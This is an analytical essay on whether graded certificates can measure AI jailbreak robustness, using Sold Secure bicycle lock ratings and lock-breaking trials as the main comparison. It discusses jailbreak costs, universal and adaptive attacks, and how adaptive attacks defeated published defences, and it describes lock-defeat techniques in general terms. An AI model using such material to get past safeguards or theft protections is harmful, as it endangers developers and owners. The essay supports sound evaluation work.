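# Can a graded certificate for AI jailbreak robustness track the real cost of an attack? Lessons from bicycle lock ratings

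## What does a graded security certificate promise?

A graded security certificate is a published tier, such as Bronze or Gold, that a testing body awards to a product for resisting a specified attack. Many British bicycle locks carry one from Sold Secure, a test house whose technicians attack each lock with a chosen set of tools for a fixed time. Gold means the lock should resist attack for five minutes. Reid (2008), in *Gone in 42 seconds!*, reported that a strong man with bolt croppers cut through an £85 Gold chain in 26.1 seconds.

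Evaluators have since begun to grade AI models in a similar way. They measure how much work or money it takes to get a model to help with something its developer has tried to prevent, such as making a chemical weapon, and publish the results side by side. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that this cost $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. The example of the chain raises the question of what "more than $14,000" means, and most of the answer applies to both bicycle locks and AI models.

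### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures against harmful output: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and controlling who may hold an account. Developers usually use several at once. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls, offline monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses.

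Some jailbreaks work on only one question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers define the term differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies it to added text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's figures, requires success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The same discovery could therefore count as a break in one test but not in another. Testers care about universality because a person planning real harm has many questions to ask. Anthropic points out that when the harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

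A pass-or-fail certificate would not have separated the AI models of a year ago, but a graded one would have shown large differences in the effort needed to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that every system it had tested could still be jailbroken. For some models, however, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

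### Who wants a tier

A graded security certificate promises buyers a way to compare products. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that customers would pay for secure software if they could recognise it, but that even experts had little more than crude heuristics for comparing products. Vendors had tried counting security features, but competitors copied the features and every vendor claimed to sell the most secure product. Developers get no return on protection that customers can't perceive, so Schechter proposed measuring security by the cost of breaking in. Similarly, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether AI safeguards work or how they compare across models. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different kinds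 of attacker.

In June 2026, the US government had to respond to a reported jailbreak without an agreed scale for its severity. Within days of Fable 5's release, officials heard that outside researchers had jailbroken it. Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and non-universal, while the administration stressed the credibility of its source. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. CNAS, which recounts the episode, blames the lack of a settled process for judging severity. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. That scale grades jailbreaks that have already been found, whereas a certificate would grade the model itself. A government could then require a minimum tier in its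 purchasing rules, a use that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes for FAR.AI's own standard.

Insurers are currently uneasy about AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that their withdrawal could slow the technology's use. Rosanes (2026), in *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed*, reported that a jailbreak of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot raised questions that were still unresolved under cyber and technology liability policies. The startup AIUC pairs insurance for AI agents with its own certification standard, and told Fortune (2025) that the combination gives businesses the confidence they need to adopt AI.

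### The cheapest attack

All of these people want to know the attack cost, which is the least time, money, skill and risk of getting caught that a successful attack requires. Schechter's version, the "cost to break", is the lowest expected cost for *anyone* to discover and exploit a vulnerability. Attackers choose their own method, so a product is only as strong as the method with the lowest attack cost. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

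The idea comes from cryptography, where analysts estimate the cost of an attack by assuming the attacker uses the cheapest current tools and the best known techniques. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) traces it to the "work factor" of classical security, the computational effort needed to break a system whose design the attacker already knows. The paper applies the idea to jailbreaks by comparing attack methods at equal spending.

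In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with ample computing power and ask only whether a defence can be broken, not how much breaking it costs. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not be treated as computationally hard to break. That standard is sensible for someone designing defences, but it is less help to someone choosing between two products that will both eventually be broken. Schechter's answer, "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do", still seems right for that choice.

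### Why a test can only cap the cost

No tester can try every attack. A test has a tool list, meaning the tools or attack methods that it allows, and a few people to use them. Write *C* for the real attack cost, the minimum over all the attacks open to anyone. Write *T* for the lowest cost among the attacks on the tool list, in the hands of those particular testers. Every attack on the list is also an attack open to someone, so the minimum over the longer list cannot be the larger of the two:

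*C* ≤ *T*

If the list contains the cheapest attack and the testers are as good at it as anybody, *T* equals *C*. Otherwise *T* is too high. *T* cannot be too low if the testers count everything they spent, including the price of any special equipment. Both are expected costs, though, so one lucky attempt can come in under *C*. Timm and colleagues concede that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit; for everyone else the figures give a relative comparison, "not an absolute price".

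A test also has a budget *B*, which may be five minutes or a sum of money. If the tester breaks the product within that budget, the real cost *C* is no higher than what the tester spent, and this remains true unless the product changes. Schechter notes that a researcher's offer to sell a working exploit also puts an upper limit on the cost to break, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. If the product survives, the tester has learned that the listed attacks cost more than *B* when this tester carries them out. The tester has learned nothing about attacks that are not on the list, so *C* could still be close to zero.

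Suppose a lock can be cut with a hacksaw in six minutes or forced open with a small hydraulic jack in ten seconds. If the test's tool list includes the hacksaw but not the jack, the lock withstands five minutes of sawing and earns a five-minute grade. The technicians have done their work properly and everything in their report is true, but an attacker with a jack can still open the lock in ten seconds.

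Buyers tend to read such a grade as a guaranteed minimum. Reid reads it this way in the caption to the severed chain: "It's supposed to last five minutes or more". FAR.AI's "more than $14,000" is a minimum cost for searching FAR.AI's own pool of attack combinations in the way FAR.AI searched it. It is easy to misread as a minimum price for an attack, and the announcement warns that the figure "is not a certificate of safety".

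Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a single failure shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may have a flaw nobody has found. Herley also considers avoiding this problem by defining security as meeting a list of goals. A graded certificate is such a list, and anyone can check whether a product meets it. But an attacker who uses a method outside the list can still do the damage, and it is then hard to maintain that meeting the list was what the owner wanted.

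### Static and adaptive attacks

For AI models, the attacks missing from the tool list are often the ones that respond to the defence. A static attack is one that its author fixes in advance and that does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or revises against the particular defence it faces. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) draws the line by what the attacker gets to see: a static attack never observes the deployed defence, while an adaptive attacker watches how each attempt turns out and rewrites the next one. (That work concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, but the distinction carries over to jailbreaks.)

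Timm and colleagues use the word "dynamic" for attacks that search repeatedly against a live target. They still class an attack as static if another AI model rewrites the request once without seeing any reply, or if the attacker sends a scripted follow-up whatever the target answered. A static attacker is like a bicycle thief who works through the tools he packed at home, while an adaptive attacker is like one who looks at the lock, goes away and comes back with a jack.

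Testers have a practical reason to prefer static attacks, which are cheap to run in bulk and allow a fair comparison because they are identical for every product. The industry consortium MLCommons built its draft jailbreak benchmark from publicly known attacks, and FAR.AI left dynamic methods out of the first version of its standard because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. But static attacks can miss serious weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

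### Could a test ever set a minimum?

Schechter thought so, and his proposal is the most serious challenge to the one-sided view. A developer offers a standing reward for every new flaw and fixes each one reported until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, and would earn more that way than by selling it to a criminal at a lower price. When reports stop, that is evidence that the next flaw costs more to find than the reward. The public can use any tools, so the scheme can't miss an attack because its tool wasn't on a list, as happened with the jack.

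The remaining assumption is that people able to find the flaw know of the offer, believe the developer will pay, and prefer the money to whatever else they could do with the discovery. Herley's point applies to this assumption too, because a month without a claim doesn't prove it. The scheme also requires that the maker can keep repairing the product, which is easier with a filter on a company's servers than with a lock already chained to a railing. Still, a large reward that has gone unclaimed for a long time seems better evidence of a minimum attack cost than surviving any number of attacks from a fixed list, which is the evidence behind an ordinary certificate.

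### Absolute figure, rank order, pass or fail

A grade that overstates the time or money an attack takes may still be useful, depending on what its reader needs. A reader might need the actual minutes or dollars, the order of products from easiest to hardest to break, or only which products clear a stated bar. Two more invented locks show how a grade can get one of these right and another wrong. The test again allows the hacksaw, omits the jack and sets the bar at five minutes.

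| Lock | Hacksaw (on the list) | Jack (not on the list) | Test result | Real attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 10 seconds | Pass | 10 seconds |
| B | 4 minutes | 40 seconds | Fail | 40 seconds |
| C | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | Fail | 5 seconds |

The absolute figure is wrong for all three locks, and would be right only if the list included the easiest attack. The rank order is partly right. C is the weakest lock against either tool, but the test ranks A above B, even though B is four times as hard to open with a jack, perhaps because its narrow shackle leaves little room for one. The order holds only if the missing attack makes every product easier to break without changing how they rank. That is a weaker requirement than a complete list, and it may often be met, but somebody has to check it. Timm and colleagues report that their ranking of models stayed the same when they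 varied the settings of their cost formula, even though the dollar amounts changed. This is reassuring about the formula, but it doesn't show whether the order would survive an attack from outside their list.

In a pass-or-fail test, a fail deserves more trust than a pass. B and C failed because somebody opened them in under five minutes, and testing them with a jack can't change that. A passed, but its pass is no guarantee that it will resist an attack for five minutes. FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard around this difference. The bar is deliberately low, covering accessible attacks that other developers' defences already stop. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model, but failing it shows that the model lacks state-of-the-art protection.

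People need different things from a tier. A shopper choosing between two locks can manage with their rank order, and a purchasing department that wants to exclude the worst products can use a failing grade. An insurer setting a premium needs much more. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says insurers need to get from an observable signal to the frequency and size of losses, and from there to a model of a whole portfolio. Its author had seen no public demonstration of this for AI. Even a correct attack cost would supply only the observable signal.

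## How does a lock earn a Sold Secure grade?

British bicycle insurers already use an observable signal of this sort, the Sold Secure grade of the customer's lock. Northumbria and Essex police founded Sold Secure in 1992 with backing from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Master Locksmiths Association, a not-for-profit trade body, now owns it, and professional locksmiths carry out its tests at a laboratory in Rugby. Sold Secure's *The Test House of Choice for Security Products* lists fees as the organisation's only source of income, with any surplus going into crime prevention. Lock makers therefore pay for the tests that decide their locks' grades, which gives the test house a reason to keep them happy.

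Makers choose whether to enter their locks. Sold Secure can fail a product, as BikeRadar's *Sold Secure bike lock ratings explained* points out, and a lock that fails goes unrated. A shopper who finds a lock with no grade can't tell whether it failed or was never tested.

### Where the tool lists come from

Police forces and insurers regularly tell Sold Secure how thieves work in their areas and which tools they use, and Sold Secure updates its specifications to match. The tool list therefore covers attacks in common use, not everything that could open a lock. It probably lags behind what thieves are doing, since police can't report a tool until somebody has stolen something with it.

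Bennetts BikeSocial, a motorcycling site that reviews locks, reports that police and the International Association of Auto Theft Investigators do not see lock picking in real motorcycle thefts. Sold Secure still tests for it, to check how well the lock is made.

Crime data can also shape the time limits. Sold Secure tests car security products for five minutes because crime statistics indicated that the average car thief wanted to spend no more than two and a half minutes getting into a vehicle and driving off. Bicycle locks at Gold are tested for the same five minutes. If the same reasoning applies to them, the figure is more a guess at how long a thief will keep trying, with a margin added, than a measure of the lock.

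### What insurers do with the grades

Most insurers will cover a bicycle only if its lock has a grade that matches the bicycle's value, according to the lock maker Litelok's guide *What Are Sold Secure Bike Locks?*. Litelok gives the example of insurers that pay up to £300 for a bicycle and accessories secured with a Bronze lock. The retailer Tredz recommends Bronze for bicycles worth less than £500 and Silver for those under £1,000, so a customer who followed its advice for a £450 bicycle could find part of the bicycle's value uninsured. The insurer Eversure publishes a long list of locks and their grades, and some other insurers offer a discount for a rated lock.

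An insurer that asks for a Gold lock is using the grade as a pass-or-fail test. It needs Gold locks to stop thieves more often than Silver ones do, but it doesn't need either kind to last a particular number of minutes.

### The test, grade by grade

Sold Secure's specification SS104 sets the rules for bicycle locks. At each grade, an experienced tester chooses tools from a permitted list and makes a series of attacks within a set time. Sold Secure's public descriptions mainly cover the kind of thief and bicycle each grade is for, while lock makers publish summaries of the tools and times. One maker's catalogue, *2024 Cycle Security* (2024), covers Bronze, Silver and Gold, and Litelok gives the same time as the catalogue for each of these grades.

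| Grade | Examples of permitted tools | Time to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal Cycle Bronze | Screwdriver, small hammer, junior hacksaw | 1 minute |
| Pedal Cycle Silver | Small bolt croppers, full-size hacksaw, pipe wrench, crowbar | 3 minutes |
| Pedal Cycle Gold | Carbide-tipped hacksaw, larger croppers and crowbars, lump hammer | 5 minutes |
| Pedal Cycle Diamond and Powered Cycle Gold | A fuller list than Pedal Cycle Gold, probably including the largest croppers and drills | 5 minutes |
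| Powered Cycle Diamond | A longer list again, including angle grinders | 5 minutes, including 90 seconds with a grinder |

The last two rows are partly reconstructed, because Litelok describes a single "Diamond" grade, with a five-minute minimum and a grinder attack, while Sold Secure has two. The reasons for separating them as the table does are below.

The test time and the tools both change from Bronze to Gold, so the minutes are not a single scale of strength. A Bronze lock has lasted one minute against tools that a thief can hide under a coat, but it might last only a few seconds against the croppers used in the Gold test. A Gold lock's five minutes therefore don't make it five times as strong as a Bronze lock. In terms of the earlier formula, each grade has its own budget *B*, which means little without that grade's tool list.

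Above Gold, the grades differ mainly in the tools a lock must resist. In ETA's *Sold Secure Diamond rated* (2022), Guy McCaffery, Sold Secure's laboratory manager, described Diamond as resisting a "higher complete tool list". The required time falls for the angle grinder, a handheld power tool that cuts metal with a spinning disc. The Beast, a motorcycle chain from Oxford Products, earned its Powered Cycle Diamond grade by withstanding pliers, bolt croppers, a drill and 90 seconds of grinding, according to Sold Secure.

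Withstanding a grinder for ninety seconds is a much harder test than Gold's five minutes. In a letter quoted in Cycling Weekly's *We sliced open Hiplok's new anti angle grinder lock*, the founders of the lock maker Hiplok wrote that grinders "can cut through even the highest rated locks in seconds". They were selling a grinder-resistant lock at the time, but the cycling site road.cc also found that a grinder would get through most locks in well under five minutes.

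### Which Diamond includes an angle grinder?

Sold Secure grades locks on two scales. The Pedal Cycle scale runs from Bronze to Diamond. The Powered Cycle scale, for e-bikes, scooters and motorcycles, has only Gold and Diamond. The scales overlap. Sold Secure states that Pedal Cycle Diamond and Powered Cycle Gold use "the exact same tools, attack methods, and time limits". A lock can carry both labels, as the Chainlok 10 does in lock maker Squire's catalogue, *Bike Locks 2024* (2024).

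Published guides disagree on whether the Diamond standard covers angle grinders. *Grinder-resistant locks* (2026), a group test in Cycle magazine, says that even Diamond, the top standard, has no specification for resisting them. The Best Bike Lock's *Sold Secure Diamond Bike Locks* says that Diamond tests include them. BikeRadar lists grinders among the attacks that Sold Secure uses but doesn't link them to either scale.

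Sold Secure's grade descriptions list angle grinders, power tools and machine-based testing under Powered Cycle Diamond. The description of Powered Cycle Gold mentions "an extensive attack with heavy duty tools" but no grinder. Pedal Cycle Diamond has the same test as Powered Cycle Gold, so it does not include a grinder attack. Squire's summary of the six grades is consistent with this, as it uses the words "Tested with angle grinders" only for Powered Cycle Diamond.

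In one sentence of its answers to common questions, however, Sold Secure says that rated motorcycle and e-bike locks in general have been tested against bolt croppers, angle grinders and drills. Taken literally, that would mean that Powered Cycle Gold, and therefore Pedal Cycle Diamond, includes a grinder test. The grade-by-grade description is more specific and seems more reliable, but the loose wording may help explain why so many guides get this wrong. *Cycle* is right about the top bicycle grade, and The Best Bike Lock's statement is true only of the top powered grade. A cyclist who worries about grinders needs to look for Powered Cycle Diamond, even for an ordinary bicycle.

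### How the scale has changed since 2020

Gold was the highest grade a bicycle lock could earn until 2020, when Sold Secure added Diamond above it. According to road.cc, Sold Secure's managing director, Steffan George, explained in that year's list of approved products that e-bikes could be valuable enough to need a higher level. McCaffery told Litelok that when Sold Secure wrote its bicycle and motorcycle specifications, bicycles were fairly cheap, e-bikes did not exist, and thieves attacked the two kinds of vehicle in quite different ways. The gap between the two categories narrowed as bicycles became more expensive.

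Because Sold Secure added a tier at the top, it did not have to make Gold harder to earn and downgrade locks that already had it. But the new tier changed what Gold meant to buyers. Gold was the best bicycle grade available in 2019 and the second best a year later, so a lock bought in 2019 dropped in rank without losing its grade.

In 2022 Sold Secure renamed its Bicycle category Pedal Cycle and its Motorcycle category Powered Cycle. McCaffery said the aim was to include more kinds of cycle, such as cargo e-bikes and tricycles, while keeping a gradient from the cheapest pedal cycle to the most valuable motorcycle. An older scale was still in use in May 2026, when Sold Secure certified a Yale chain as Gold for pedal cycles and Silver under a 2013 motor-scooter specification (Sold Secure, 2026). Sold Secure now describes its former Motor Scooter rating as identical to Powered Cycle, but Powered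 Cycle has no Silver grade.

Less visibly, Sold Secure stopped publishing how long a lock must resist attack. It used to describe Gold as "five minutes with a sophisticated array of tools", but had dropped such descriptions by about 2021, according to road.cc, which guessed that portable angle grinders had made them irrelevant. Sold Secure's current guide to powered grades mentions testing "for a specific amount of time" without giving the time. Squire's catalogue introduces its summary of the grades as including "typical attack duration times", but the summary lists none.

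The test may well be unchanged, and other makers still print the old figures. But a grade without a public number is harder to prove wrong. Reid could show in 2008 that Gold locks fell short because Gold was supposed to mean at least five minutes of resistance, and no lock in his trial lasted more than 42 seconds. If Gold had meant "a high level of resistance", his result would have been easier to dispute.

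### Renewal and withdrawal

Sold Secure's certificates last for about a year. The Gold certificate that Sold Secure (2026) issued for a Yale D-lock, a rigid U-shaped lock, runs from 19 May 2026 to 30 April 2027, and any later certificate for the same lock replaces it. NBS Source's *Sold Secure Bikehangar 4.0 Powered and Pedal Cycle Diamond* lists a first certificate for the Bikehangar, a secure cycle shelter, in December 2021 and the latest renewal in November 2025, which expires on 30 November 2026.

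These dates don't show whether a technician attacks a new sample every year. Renewal could rest on paperwork, such as the maker's assurance that the design hasn't changed. Some resubmission does seem necessary, though. The Best Bike Lock's *Bike Lock Comparison Table* tracks locks that have lost their grades, usually because the maker hasn't resubmitted them for testing and occasionally because Sold Secure has moved them to a lower grade. Sold Secure says it amends the entry for any product that no longer achieves its grade, and that its list stays up to date while other websites may not.

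A lock can lose its grade because it does worse against the current test, or because its maker stopped paying to certify an old model. A buyer would want to know which, since only the first is a warning about the lock. The lock's box can also still show the old grade after the online list is updated. Sold Secure sensibly advises cyclists to check that a lock *currently* holds the grade their insurer requires, but this leaves the checking to the people least likely to know that grades expire.

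### What the grade leaves out

A grade may not cover everything sold with the lock. Shops often sell a D-lock with a cable for securing a wheel, but the grade applies only to the D-lock. The Yale certificate explicitly excludes the cable. Eversure's list includes a similar warning about locks with built-in alarms, because Sold Secure does not test the alarm.

A lock's protection also depends on how the owner uses it. BikeRadar advises fitting the lock tightly around the bicycle and off the ground, to leave a thief less room for leverage, and fastening it to something immovable. Even a Diamond lock protects very little if a thief can lift the bicycle over the post it is locked to. Sold Secure cannot assess any of this when it tests locks in Rugby. It leaves the supplier and the buyer to decide whether a product suits a particular use, and accepts no responsibility for losses from relying on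 its approved list.

The test also leaves out the fear of being caught, which is part of the attack cost. A laboratory technician can make as much noise as the job requires. The test reflects exposure only indirectly, through the time an attack takes and the choice of tools. Bronze, for example, allows tools that a thief could easily conceal. Sold Secure recommends settings for its grades, such as Bronze for a short café stop in a low-risk area, but these recommendations are not test results. In a leaflet that Hadnall Parish Council publishes, the police design scheme Secured by Design advises choosing parking that is well lit, overlooked and, if possible, in view of a camera.

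The same lock can therefore be much easier to attack at some places and times than at others. road.cc argues that a grinder is loud and conspicuous enough to put most thieves off using one on a crowded high street. It also describes how professional thieves get round this by damaging the lock so that the owner can't open it and has to leave the bicycle, then coming back late at night with heavier tools.

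## Why did locks rated for five minutes fail in seconds?

Heavy tools also explain most of the results when Cycle magazine attacked a batch of locks for its February/March 2008 issue. Reid bought the locks and recruited two strong men, Mr X and Mr Y, who were not thieves but worried that locks protected bicycles and motorcycles poorly. They had small cable cutters, 36-inch bolt croppers and a "stubby" bottle jack, which is a hydraulic jack that fits in a coat pocket.

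| Lock | Price | Sold Secure grade | Tool | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | £3 | None | Cable cutters | 1 second |
| Cable | £8.99 | Bronze | Cable cutters | 2.2 seconds |
| Combination cable | £24.99 | Gold | Cable cutters | 10.6 seconds |
| Chain and padlock | £19 | None | 36-inch croppers | 1.8 seconds |
| Chain and padlock | £84.99 | Gold | 36-inch croppers | 26.1 seconds |
| 11 mm chain and small shackle | £100 | Gold | 36-inch croppers | 37.3 seconds |
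| D-lock | £34.99 | Gold | Bottle jack | 10 seconds |
| D-lock | £55 | Gold | Bottle jack | 42.7 seconds |

The five Gold locks lasted between 10 and 42.7 seconds, a thirtieth to a seventh of the five minutes their grade implied. Other certificates were no more reliable. Both expensive chains also had approval from ART, a Dutch standards body. The £84.99 chain had a third approval, from Thatcham, whose motorcycle standards Reid calls tougher, but it broke faster than the other.

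Reid's text and table differ on some details. He writes that no Gold lock lasted longer than 42 seconds and that the expensive chains took more than 40 seconds of hard effort, but the table lists one Gold lock at 42.7 seconds and neither chain above 37.3. The Gold cable lock costs £50 in the text and £24.99 in the table, and Reid describes cutting it with small bolt croppers in one place and cable cutters in another. These differences are a reason not to rely on the exact times, but none of them brings a lock close to five minutes.

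### Why the Gold locks failed

Mr X and Mr Y broke four of the five Gold locks with 36-inch croppers and a bottle jack, neither of which Sold Secure's testers used. Reid was probably mistaken when he wrote that the testers' tool list had no bolt cutters at all. BikeRadar's *Kryptonite hit back after TV bike theft documentary* printed a fuller version of the list after a television programme in July 2007. It included 16-inch croppers at the middle level and 24-inch croppers at the top level, which Gold locks had to withstand. Both versions also included a scissor jack.

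An extra foot of handle on the croppers seems to make a chain much easier to cut. For *Locks*, in the October/November 2014 issue of Cycle, Atkinson attacked four locks for five minutes each with 600 mm (24-inch) croppers, a long crowbar and a hacksaw, which cost about £60 in total. All four survived, including a Gold chain with 10 mm links that the croppers barely marked. With 36-inch croppers, Reid's helpers cut two Gold chains in under 40 seconds. In the 2007 programme, a chain supplier with 42-inch croppers cut through Gold products in as little as three seconds.

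The figures come from different chains and different attackers, so they are not a controlled comparison, but the pattern has a simple explanation. If croppers can't exert enough force to cut the steel, extra time hardly helps. A chain could resist 24-inch croppers for an hour and still give way to 36-inch croppers almost at once.

Strength mattered as well. One person cut the £100 chain in 37.3 seconds, but Reid could not cut it with the same croppers, however hard he tried. BikeSocial's *How we tested motorcycle chains and locks* describes a similar trial in which two testers of about 13 stone (83 kg) had to take turns on some chains, and warns that results vary significantly with technique. Differences in strength and technique probably explain less of the gap than the tools do, since Sold Secure's testers are also experienced, but they do mean that the time needed to cut a chain depends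 on who is cutting it.

The jack worked only when it had room inside the shackle and the right angle, and Mr Y gave up on one lock that he couldn't move into place. Reid similarly advises wrapping a chain with little or no slack, because a tight chain is harder to attack. Mr Y's two D-lock times therefore depended partly on how those locks were fitted. An owner who filled the shackle with frame and post might have kept the jack out.

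The Gold cable lock is the most awkward case for Sold Secure, because a tester with 24-inch croppers had a more powerful cutter than the one that got through it in 10.6 seconds. Reid found that bending the armour exposed a joint, and he cut there. Perhaps the testers never tried that. Or perhaps the lock in the shop was less well made than the sample that had earned the grade. Trading Standards, the local consumer-protection service, was considering that possibility for motorcycle locks at the time.

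### Did the higher grades last longer?

The order of the grades matched the results much better than the rated minutes did. Among the cable locks, the ungraded one lasted 1 second, the Bronze one 2.2 and the Gold one 10.6. Against the croppers, the ungraded chain lasted 1.8 seconds and the Gold chains 26.1 and 37.3. The jack provides no evidence about the order, since Reid's helpers used it only on Gold locks, and the trial included no Silver lock.

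All five Gold locks outlasted the other three locks. If grades had nothing to do with breaking times, there would be only a 1 in 56 chance of the other three being the quickest to break. This is decent evidence for the unsurprising conclusion that Gold locks were stronger than cheap ungraded ones.

In this trial, price predicted which locks would last longer even better than the grades did. Of any two locks, the more expensive one lasted longer against each of the three tools, including when both were rated Gold.

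Eight attempts can't show much beyond that. Reid reports one attempt on one sample of each lock, and he did not choose the locks at random. A different grip or angle might have reversed the order of the two D-locks or of the two expensive chains. Cycle's *Lock it and/or lose it* (2023) later described 42 seconds as the time needed to break "the toughest Sold Secure Gold lock we had", but nobody used the jack on the chains or the croppers on the D-locks, so the trial can't show which lock was toughest.

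### Sold Secure's reply and the official inquiry

The dispute had started the previous summer, when ITV London's programme "Gone in 60 Seconds" showed staff from Almax, a chain supplier in Newcastle, cutting Gold-rated chains from Kryptonite, Abus and Squire. The chains had links of 10 to 14 mm, according to The Best Bike Lock.

Kryptonite (2007) objected that a competitor had performed the test and that Kryptonite had seen only an edited video. In its fuller statement, in BikeBiz's *Kryptonite questions methods used in lock break TV show*, the company said that thieves did not commonly use 42-inch cutters, which cost about £291 to £360. Almax's co-owner replied that the programme makers had also filmed her company's bicycle chain resisting the same attack but had left this out. She told BikeRadar that her real complaint was with Sold Secure's quality marks.

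Kryptonite also said that its staff tested locks until they failed, with tools including 42-inch cutters and hydraulic devices. If so, the company knew roughly how its chain would perform against the tools that defeated it on television, while buyers knew only that it was rated "Gold".

Sold Secure told BikeRadar that it was investigating chain testing in more detail, but no results seem to be public. Reid quoted it defending the tools on its list as those "a typical burglar would carry". Sold Secure now tests Gold locks with larger croppers than Silver ones, but that difference was already in the 2007 list, so it is not evidence of a change.

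Northampton Trading Standards began testing motorcycle locks by attacking them, after complaints about the claims on them. Farrell reported in *Sold Secure theft resistance claims under scrutiny* that these were screening tests, used to decide whether to run formal ones. A Trading Standards source pointed out that Sold Secure could not test every product a company makes or imports. Sold Secure declined to comment.

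The only available account of the outcome is a reader's comment under a blog post, *Sold Sincere?* (2008). The commenter said he was the man in a video of chains being cropped. He wrote that several "5 Minute" chains were cut in front of the officers, who then decided to do nothing. He was campaigning on the issue, and no official statement confirms or contradicts him. Even if he was right about the chains, the officers may have concluded that the claim on the packaging was true because it referred to a defined test.

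### Trials with angle grinders

Cordless angle grinders have since changed what counts as a demanding test. In 2025 road.cc tested 19 locks costing from £30 to almost £290. One staff member attacked each lock for up to a minute with 600 mm croppers, using new jaws every time. If the lock survived or was too thick for the croppers, he had two minutes with a grinder, with a full battery and a fresh disc. The clock ran until he could remove the bicycle, even if that took more than one cut.

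One lock failed the cropper test, the grinder defeated eleven in 13 to 94 seconds, and seven withstood both. According to road.cc's review, the lock that failed the cropper test, a £39.99 Master Lock chain, was graded Silver and lasted 41 seconds. Silver nominally means three minutes, but in the 2007 list only the Gold test included croppers as long as those used on this chain. If the Silver list is still similar, the chain may have deserved its grade. Master Lock replied that the chain passed Sold Secure's tests every year, which suggests that renewal involves more than paperwork, at least for this lock.

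Among the cheaper D-locks whose grades road.cc names, those with the higher grade lasted longer against the grinder. A £30 Gold lock lasted 33 seconds, and two Diamond locks at about £50 lasted 42 and 94 seconds. The 42-second lock may not have been Diamond, because Master Lock, in its reply about the chain, described a D-lock at a comparable price as Gold. The Pedal Cycle Diamond grade requires no resistance to a grinder, so neither result contradicts it. But some of the seven locks that survived were also Diamond, so a shopper could not have told from the word "Diamond" alone whether a lock would last 42 seconds or outlast the grinder's disc.

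Price was also a poorer guide than in Reid's trial. The £30 lock lasted longer than several others costing up to £124.99. Price did matter at the top of the range, since all seven locks that survived cost at least £149.99 and six cost about £200 or more, according to road.cc.

In *Group test*, Cycle's winter 2025/26 trial of grinder-resistant locks, Kesteven tested six of the same seven survivors. He allowed himself five minutes per lock and as many discs as he needed. He measured how far he cut through one side of the shackle, though cutting one side often isn't enough to free a bicycle.

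| Lock | road.cc: up to two minutes, one disc | Kesteven: up to five minutes, discs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| OnGuard RockSolid | Disc worn out in 30 seconds, minimal damage | One side cut in 66 seconds of grinding, two discs |
| Litelok X1 | Disc worn out in 85 seconds, clear dent | One side cut in 158 seconds |
| Hiplok D1000 | Disc worn out in 75 seconds, some damage | Half of one side in 110 seconds, three discs |
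| Litelok X3 | Survived, little metal cut | A quarter of one side in five minutes |
| Abus Granit Super Extreme | Survived, little metal cut | A quarter or slightly more of one side in five minutes |
| Kryptonite New York Diamond | Disc worn out in 34 seconds, slight groove | About a tenth of one side, three discs |

The Kryptonite lock was very hard to cut in every trial, but results for the OnGuard differed sharply. The OnGuard ruined road.cc's disc faster than any other lock, yet it was the quickest for Kesteven to cut. He suspected that the choice of disc explained the difference, because he had seen other tests in which the lock's coating wore a disc away without any damage to the steel. Two testers who both report using "an angle grinder" can therefore rank the same locks differently because they used different discs. For a lock like this, a tool list should specify the disc as well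 as the machine.

It can also be unclear which version of a lock was tested. After the German consumer group Warentest publicised a video of a TiGr lock failing against a bolt cutter in five seconds, the maker told Bike Hugger (*TiGR Lock Break Update*) that the lock was the thinner of two versions sold under the TiGr name.

Which?'s *Best bike locks* describes a method that removes some of the variation between attackers. Machines apply the same loads to every lock: a cutting force of 55 kilonewtons (about two and a half times that of a standard bolt cutter), a pull of 10 kilonewtons, and five blows from a 3 kg weight within 90 seconds. An expert then has three minutes to defeat the lock with tools suited to its type, which can include a battery-powered grinder. Combining the two tests seems better than using either alone, because the machines make the comparison fair and the expert can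 look for a weak joint.

Which? publishes the scores of individual locks only to its members. It says publicly that the best locks resist grinders, saws and bolt cutters "for several minutes", and that the locks it tested cost between £16 and £120. This seems inconsistent with road.cc's results, in which nothing under £149.99 lasted more than 94 seconds against the grinder. Different lock models, grinder discs or definitions of a broken lock might explain the discrepancy, but the public description isn't detailed enough to tell.

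### The lock that opened with a pen

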